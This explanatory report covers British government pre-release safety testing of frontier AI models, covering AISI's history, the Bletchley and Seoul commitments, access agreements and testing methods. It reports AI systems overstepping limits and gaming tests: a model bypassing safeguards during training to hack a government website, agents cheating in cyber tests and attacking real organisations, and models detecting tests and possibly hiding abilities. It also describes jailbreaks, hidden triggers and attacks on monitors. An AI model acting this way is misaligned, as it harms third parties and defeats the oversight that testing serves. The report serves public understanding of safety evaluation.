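# Government safety testing of frontier AI models before release: the UK approach and the dispute over speed and access

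## What is pre-deployment testing, and why did governments take it up?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Until 2023, developers mostly did this themselves. Since November of that year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, has done it too. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have let AISI staff use some of their new models before release. The staff look for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for ways to get around the safeguards meant to prevent such help. No British law requires the companies to take part, and AISI does not approve or ban models.

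The models in question are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model therefore stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 used a slightly broader definition that also included specialised systems whose abilities could cause as much harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*.

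A new model can reach users in stages. A developer's own staff may use it inside the company, often before any customer does, which is called internal deployment. The developer may then give access to a few chosen customers, and later to everyone through an app or a paid programming interface (API). Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

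A model may therefore have been running for months before its pre-release test, and things also go wrong during that time. In September 2026, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A test in the last week before launch could not have prevented that. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment among ten gaps in the British arrangements.

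### Testing ability and testing safeguards

A capability test measures the most a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software and write the code to exploit it, or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Testers give the model tools and computing time and try to draw out its best performance. They prefer to test with its refusals switched off, because when a model refuses, they cannot tell whether it could have answered.

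In a safeguards test, the tester tries to get harmful help from a model while its protections are in place. These protections are the model's trained refusals and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. A trick that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards can give very different results. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both kinds on models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that the models supplied knowledge that could be put to harmful use in some areas and struggled in others, but that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. Weak safeguards are a small concern when a model can do little harm, and a larger one as its abilities grow. Later in 2024, British and American government testers examined a version of Anthropic's Claude. TIME's *Inside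 the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that this version beat every model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research, while jailbreaks still routinely defeated its safeguards.

### Why a government should do it

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the best-known reason at the close of the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he complained that only the companies had been testing their own models, and said that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". A company that has spent heavily on a model has a commercial reason to launch it whatever the test results. The complaint still applied three years later. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for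 an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarised the evidence as showing that each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges for itself whether that threshold has been met.

This argument supports testing by any outsider, including a university or a private laboratory. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, argued for governments in TIME on grounds of legitimacy. She said decisions about such risks belong to a body that represents the public, and she saw few candidates other than governments.

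Secrecy is the more practical reason. Defence scientists and intelligence officers are better placed than a software company to judge whether a model's answer would really help a weapon-maker. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners of the institute in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). AISI's recruits must pass security vetting. In practice the advantage is smaller than it seems, because AISI's testers usually reached the models on the companies' own computers and, TIME reports, agreed not to type classified information into them. They used stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on working with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. Classified knowledge can presumably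 still help officials choose a good stand-in and judge the answer, even though testers don't ask the model the secret question itself.

A release can also be hard to take back. A company that runs a model on its own machines can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, though it cannot undo harm already done. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither, because it cannot recall the copies. Testing before release should therefore be worth most for open-weight models, which puts Britain in an awkward position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that Chinese developers in particular produce such models, outside the reach of British law. By January 2025, TIME could name three models that AISI had tested before launch. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three were closed. Kyle promised that the institute would test models "wherever they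 come from, open or closed", but if it tests an open-weight model after publication, it can warn of a danger only when the model can no longer be withdrawn.

The UK government itself put a different purpose first. AISI's mission, according to its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI. Tests done for this purpose serve ministers at least as much as developers, because a government that has seen a model early has some time to prepare its hospitals, banks and police, whether or not the developer changes anything. Testing can serve this purpose even if AISI never stops a launch, and of the reasons for testing, this one is the easiest to reconcile with AISI's lack of legal powers.

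### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

The companies agreed to give the UK government access to their models before the institute existed. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street and, according to TIME, got each of them to agree that a new task force of British officials could test their latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government dropped the request because it had decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than getting the weights.

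A broader group discussed pre-deployment testing on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's statement of what the session concluded. It lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with the European Union. China is not on the list, though it had signed the summit's general declaration the day before. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

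The participants acknowledged that developers should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment. They also accepted that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place "before and after" deployment, especially for risks to national security and public safety and for serious harm to society. Governments would develop their own capacity to test models, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where a model was to be deployed, when they could do so safely.

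The agreement leaves out much of what would be needed to check whether such a promise is kept. The participants did not set how long a test should last or what kind of access a tester should have. They also did not settle what a company must do if a government finds something alarming, or whether it must wait for the result before it launches. A company that stays away faces no penalty, and no body exists to impose one. Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement", but the UK government text uses softer language, in which the participants "recognised", "acknowledged" and shared an "ambition". Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that day in the UK government press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

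Under the statement, governments are to see to the testing of models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models come from American companies, so on a literal reading the main responsibility lies with the US government. Britain's claim to a role rests on a provision that countries where a model is deployed may still protect their own citizens, and on whatever the British government could arrange with each company.

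Doubts soon arose about whether developers would give AISI the access they had promised. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico story reporting that three of four major developers had not yet done so. The next month, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the AI Security Institute progress report of "real engagement" from the leading companies and confirmed that his staff had tested a frontier model before its deployment. Both accounts can be true, and the Bletchley text set no deadline for providing access.

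### What the Seoul commitments added

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the Bletchley companies, along with Samsung, Naver, Cohere, IBM, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are more detailed than the Bletchley statement, but most of the detail is about what companies do themselves. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

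*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA has archived in full, is loosely worded on outside testing. The companies agreed to assess risk before deployment and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". These evaluations might come from independent testers, "home governments" or other bodies that those governments consider suitable. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

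"Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the original sixteen signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was its American parent, Google. So the Seoul text, like the Bletchley one, supports government testing but gives the British government in particular little claim to do it.

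### The institute

When Hogarth took charge of the task force in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute that November, with £100 million of public money. The institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers.

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a statement ten days later, Kyle argued that the new name better described what the team had always done. He said it worked on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not police free speech or decide what counts as bias. He also announced a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. The interest in AI systems that escape human control continued after the change.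 Kyle mentioned possible risks "from the models themselves", and the institute still lists control and alignment (whether a system does what its makers intend) among its research areas.

AISI's place in government has changed more than its work. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. That office also houses a taskforce whose job is to unlock AI's benefits for growth, so AISI still works alongside officials who have good reasons to keep AI companies happy. But the prime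 minister does listen to AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that in late November 2026 he read aloud to a committee of MPs from a letter of advice AISI had sent him that weekend. AISI thought AI abilities could outrun the means of controlling them, but it was very uncertain about this.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure according to the Associated Press (2026). The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Reports of the announcement gave no period for the sum, which would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year but raise it by less than half if spread over four.

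Staff cost a lot in this field. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists a top salary of £145,000. Almost half of that is a technical allowance on top of civil service pay.

This funding does not give AISI the power to decide whether a model is released. The government wrote at the outset, in a passage that Pinsent Masons quote, that AISI's evaluations would not designate any system "safe" and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Part of the reason is scientific, since a test that finds no danger may have missed one. Irving told TIME that evaluation was not yet good enough to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies.

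The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in a November 2026 report that "AISI is not a regulator", and called for a separate body with legal powers. If AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe to launch, AISI can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides.

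## On what terms does the UK see a model before release?

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Four developers have announced agreements with the institute or its parent department: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Of the published texts, only Google DeepMind's includes a promise of access to models, and it does not specify whether that access comes before release. The detailed terms of the tests are not public.

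### The four agreements

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department at the time. These written statements of intentions are voluntary and have no legal force, so the government could not go to court if a company withheld a model.

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the Anthropic memorandum on 13 February 2025, the day before the institute changed its name. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about matters other than safety, such as using AI to help people find government information online. In its one sentence on safety, the two sides state that they "will continue their research collaboration" on the abilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI.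 The memorandum does not mention unreleased models. Anthropic presented it mainly as a way to improve public services.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is looser still. The parties agree to work together on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" a larger partnership between OpenAI and AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI accurately described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

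Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. Sunak announced similar "early or priority access" in June 2023, and the meaning of the phrase is no clearer now. The memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools, including its weather and genome models, so "priority" does not have to mean "before release". The parties did not set a testing window (the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release) or specify which version of a model AISI should get.

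On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a second memorandum, on joint research. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said the company would share its "proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared data and ideas but not models. This may be only a difference in drafting, because both announcements describe the research as an addition to model testing already under way. Isaac and Larter say that testing began when the institute was founded in November 2023.

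In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* refers to "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", but its passage on Britain covers research into testing methods, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. AISI's short notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, gives no terms of access. CAISI was more explicit, announcing that its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI would let it evaluate their models before deployment, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*.

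The UK has no publicly known agreement with xAI, Meta, Amazon or Mistral AI, although all four took part in the Bletchley session on testing. Nor is any agreement known with the Chinese developers. Unannounced agreements may exist, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an open-weight model without one by downloading it after release. For example, AISI and CAISI have published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

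AISI's access goes beyond these texts, and some of it predates them. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Anthropic did not sign anything with DSIT until eight months later. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons business committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. His letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

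These arrangements may well contain the details missing from the memorandums. Outsiders cannot check, so it is hard for them to tell whether a company has broken a promise or never made one. Anthropic broke no published commitment when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI.

### Levels of access and their risks

Access before release can range from using a chat window to working in the company's offices. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, a tester can ask a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives full access to the workings. The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on this depth and on the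 information and time a tester gets.

Deeper access worries developers because a tester, or someone who steals a tester's password, could do more damage with it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They drew on three workshops and consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for the kinds of access and danger most relevant here. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

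| What the tester gets | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| A view of the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Ability to change the model | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Standing instructions and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
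| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert judgements and do not measure how often anything has gone wrong. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. AISI is not a regulator, but it is a government body with vetted staff, so some of the dangers may be smaller there.

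### What a tester can find out

A tester with the same access as a customer can look for jailbreaks and obvious dangerous abilities. Nobody can try every question, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at writing prompts. The developer's main fear at this level is distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a copy on them. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers review patterns of queries, watermark the answers and forbid testers by contract from collecting answers for training. The "high" rating for getting round safeguards matters less than it seems, because every customer will have the same opportunity once the model is released.

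The next step is to switch off the safeguards, which testers prefer when they measure ability. A developer can do this by providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and disabling the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a dishonest evaluator who uses such a version to help with a cyberattack. The proposed protections are background checks, logins that expire, and a record of who did what. AISI should find these conditions easier to meet than a small private evaluator would, because its recruits already go through security vetting.

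Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who can read it can better judge whether a model was unable to do a task or held back, and they may notice dangerous plans that never appear in the answer. A developer may prefer to show only a summary because, according to Hurel and colleagues, a rival could use the reasoning to train a copy of the model. They recommend rules on how testers store, send and retain transcripts.

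The two papers differ on how sensitive the full reasoning is. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1, the lowest level. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three levels but put it in AL2. A company's offer of "AL1 access" could therefore include the full reasoning or leave it out, even though the scheme is meant to give everyone a common language.

Testers can concentrate on the most likely gaps in a model's safeguards if they know how its classifiers are designed, how those classifiers score particular prompts and which weaknesses the developer has already found. The same information would help an attacker, so Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers view the most sensitive material only for a limited time and in a monitored environment. Hurel and colleagues also suggest coordinated disclosure, in which the tester and the developer agree on how and when to reveal a weakness.

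Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model too. At this level a tester may also see log-probabilities, which show how probable each possible next word was according to the model. These let the tester estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer without sampling thousands of answers, but they can also reveal details of the model's size and design. The ability to change a model gets the worst overall ratings in the RUSI matrix, because an intruder could strip out safety training or plant a hidden trigger. The main protection is to have testers work through an interface to an isolated environment on the developer's own computers. If the tester retrains only an isolated copy, the changes should not reach customers, so the "high"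 rating for tampering looks too pessimistic.

White-box access lets a tester watch a model's internal calculations. This could expose a model that hides an ability during tests, which is hard to establish from its answers alone. It also brings the tester closest to the weights, which developers guard most. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such access on a closed model. They suggest on-site testing or secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let a tester run an analysis without seeing the underlying secrets. Enclaves still handle very large computations poorly.

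Internal documents and conversations with staff help evaluators judge whether the developer's own tests were any good. A full internal report shows which version the company tested, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous behaviour and whether any results conflicted. Companies can offer much less. OpenAI, for example, assured the American evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, but could have checked it with the full report.

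Giving evaluators internal information could expose trade secrets. Details of the training data would help a rival rebuild the model, and an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company staff also have to spend time preparing documents and answering questions. Charnock and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, redaction, reading rooms on the company's premises and a named member of staff to coordinate the visit. Embedded assessment would go furthest, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

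### How strong is the case for caution?

Giving outsiders access to a model can lead to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a good reason for developers to keep the weights on their own computers, as companies already do when AISI tests their models, but a weaker reason to withhold a model's reasoning or the design of its safeguards.

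Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dangers they describe are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Many of their real examples involve criminals, business software or a company's own employees, and have little to do with evaluators. The lack of reported leaks from tests of closed models is mildly reassuring, though a company that had a leak would have good reasons not to disclose it.

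Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2, which includes fine-tuning and detailed information about safeguards, is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They think ordinary security measures can deal with most of the remaining danger. Hurel and colleagues also want secure access to become routine, but they give more weight to the risk that comes with even the shallowest access. A company left to choose will probably give less access than the public would want, partly because the company bears the harm from a leak, while the public bears much of the harm from a dangerous ability that testers missed.

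### What AISI has received

AISI's deepest known access has been to safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of voluntary work with AISI and CAISI. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI's post of 13 September drew attention to the deep access developers had provided. Drawing on the companies' accounts, Charnock and colleagues list the access as including several versions of the companies' classifiers and details of their design, known vulnerabilities, content policies and classifier scores. They place this level of access at AL2. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help the developers strengthen their systems.

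In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which customers never see. These monitors watch what AI systems are doing and flag misbehaviour, so they matter before release, when a model is already at work inside the company.

Time has been much scarcer. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite the model's system card (the developer's published report on its abilities, risks and tests). Even the lowest access level, AL1, includes at least 20 working days, a figure the paper takes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That same year, Anthropic gave AISI middle-level information about its safeguards, but a tester with only a few days cannot make much use of extra documents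 or deeper access.

The companies appear to have withheld some things entirely. In 2023 they refused to hand over weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no frontier company seems to have told outside evaluators more about its training data than the AL1 outline. Their survey relied on public information, and AISI may have seen more in private. But Geoffrey Irving told TIME that some necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies, which suggests that AISI's own scientists found their access too limited.

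Access also varies from model to model. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Five months later, it did not receive Mythos 5.1. By October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

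### Who may publish the results?

The published memorandums do not settle who may publish test results. They give AISI no right to publish them and the developer no right to review or block a draft. The research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, but these are research papers and need not include test results for a particular product. Any confidentiality rules must therefore be in the unpublished arrangements or agreed case by case.

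AISI can evidently publish some findings on closed models. It released its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star, and security experts cited them widely. Whether Anthropic reviewed them first is not public. In other cases the developer summarises AISI's work in its own system card, and so chooses what to mention. AISI also shares some results with other governments. It passed its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the American institute under an agreement between the two, FedScoop reported.

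The list of models tested is incomplete. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but that total does not show how many it saw before release. When Narayan confirmed in October 2026 that testing of the latest generation was under way, he named Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would show others how to do it. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require testers to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours of discovering it. But secrecy also lets a company publicise the favourable results and leave out the rest. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent testers with lasting access to the same version of a model could repeat the tests and make selective reporting harder.

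Without helping an attacker, AISI could publish which version of a model it tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and what it asked for but did not get. Readers of a system card would then know whether "tested by AISI" meant three days of questions or a month of testing with the safeguards removed.

The company decides whether to release a model, and the published memorandums do not require it to wait for AISI's results or to explain a launch that goes against AISI's advice.

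## What does the UK institute do with a model, and what has its testing changed?

AISI prepares its tests before a model arrives, runs them over days or weeks, reports to the developer and publishes some of the results. OpenAI says that government testers have helped it fix security weaknesses, though its most detailed example involves the American institute. Evidence that testing has affected launches is harder to find, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model after AISI had reported worrying results.

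### Before the model arrives

UK AISI gave its most detailed description of a test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The paper described parts of the procedure as a pilot, and AISI has since added to them.

Staff first have to choose which models to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best models available. The computing power used in training roughly predicts this, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. AISI admitted that this method could miss other dangerous systems, such as a small model built only for biology.

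In 2024 AISI's testing had four priorities: misuse of a model for chemical, biological or cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; a model's ability to act on its own; and the strength of its safeguards. For each danger, staff try to work out how an ability could lead to harm and design the test around that. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the test should use questions a beginner would ask, which AISI can take from recorded conversations with beginners. Staff also have to test different kinds of hacking separately, because a model that does badly at one may do well at another.

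The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since put more work into what models do without being asked. A model could pass every test of what it tells a criminal and still do damage by itself. In April 2026, AISI described tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research.

The team then writes the experiments, has them reviewed and drafts the report before it gets the model, which AISI calls preregistration. It settles the tasks, the scoring and the main kinds of claim in advance, but leaves the exact prompts until later because they depend on how the model behaves. Preregistration saves time when a launch is close, and should also make it harder for anyone to change what is being tested after seeing the results.

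The preparations are secret even within the institute. Each major company and each pre-deployment test has a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the sensitive material.

### Connecting the model and drawing out its abilities

Staff connect the model to Inspect, a program AISI wrote for testing AI models and made freely available in April 2024. Inspect can put questions to a model, hold a longer conversation with it, give it software tools and have another model grade its answers. AISI writes its tests for Inspect rather than for a particular model, so staff can run them as soon as the connection works and compare the results with those of earlier models.

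AISI asks developers for both the version of a model the public will get and a helpful-only version, with control over the safeguards and permission to fine-tune. Developers don't always provide all of this.

Staff next try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They try different prompts and settings, and may fine-tune the model on the kind of task they are testing. They also build a scaffold, software that lets the model use the internet, manage files or make several attempts. A determined attacker would do the same and might have months to do it. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that such an attacker could get from a model.

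Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If staff improve their prompts on the tasks they later use for scoring, they may find prompts that work only on those tasks. AISI therefore keeps separate tasks for practice and scoring. It published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. A year later, it reported that the limit testers set on computing power affects how capable a model appears.

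### Quick tests and slow ones

The quickest tests are sets of written questions. The model typically answers each in 100 to 400 words, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and another model does most of the marking. Experts write the marking guides, and AISI compares the automatic marks with human experts' marks. These tests cover a wide range of material with little effort, but they don't resemble the way people use a model. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

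Agent tasks are more realistic. The model gets tools and a goal, then works through many steps by itself. In a common type, called capture the flag, it has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. A computer can check whether it succeeded. By 2026 AISI had 95 of these narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

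In 2024 AISI was piloting a system in which quick tests decide whether slow ones are needed:

| Level | What AISI does | Reason to start it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | Looking for possible concerns | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some work by experts | A relevant rise in ability at the light level | One to two weeks |
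| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of human users | A large jump in ability, or worrying results at the standard level | Several weeks |

A quick test may miss a dangerous ability, and then nobody starts the slow test that would have found it. AISI listed this weakness among its open scientific questions and called the three levels an "ideal end state".

Experts can find things that a fixed set of questions cannot reveal. In some sessions they ask a model to help with each step of a specified crime. In others they give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Because these sessions take a lot of time, AISI usually tried each scenario only once, so a result may be partly due to luck.

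The slowest method measures whether a model helps people. Volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one, some with the model and others with a search engine. If those with the model do no better, its good exam results matter less. AISI can't run such a study for every danger, but it can use the results to judge what score on a quick test should cause concern.

A separate group tries to defeat the safeguards. One measure is how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A model can refuse almost every ordinary attempt and still fail this test, because one such method is enough to get around those refusals.

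### Reading the results

A score can be misleading, so AISI's staff also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in its cyber tests had tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as reaching the goal through an action that was forbidden or outside the scope of the task. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have credited the model with the skill the task was meant to measure, and would have missed the cheating.

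A single agent task can produce a very long transcript. AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout in early 2026 and Transect in October 2026. They help staff find the passages worth reading closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or do badly to hide an ability.

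AISI aims to give the developer its findings before release. Its staff want to talk to the developer's own testers before and during testing, partly to compare results. But they don't reveal their whole method, and they ask for guarantees that the developer won't log the tests. A developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them, which would spoil the test for later models.

AISI publishes its results last, if at all. It wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

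### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, then called US AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The table shows the new model's results beside the best results from the other three.

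| Tester | Task | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US | Improving another AI model (100% is the most humans achieved) | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The new model scored slightly lower in the American hacking test and higher in the British one. The American difference was one challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The improvement in general reasoning is more convincing. Most of the British hacking challenges were private, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training.

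On US AISI's multiple-choice biology questions, the model scored about the same as the other models and mostly well below human experts. When US AISI gave it specialised biology software in a pilot test, it sometimes beat the experts. The same model could therefore look harmless or concerning depending on its tools. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

Jailbreaks routinely defeated the safeguards on this Anthropic model. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute also used private ones. Other companies' models had the same problem, and Anthropic may have had further protections that the institutes did not test.

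The institutes called all of this preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In December they published a similar joint test of OpenAI's o1, which covered only biology, hacking and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks nobody asked for

A year later, none of the models AISI had tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025.

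That changed in July 2026, during one of AISI's own cyber tests. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and find a flag. AISI had given them real internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 incidents, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models, according to OpenAI.

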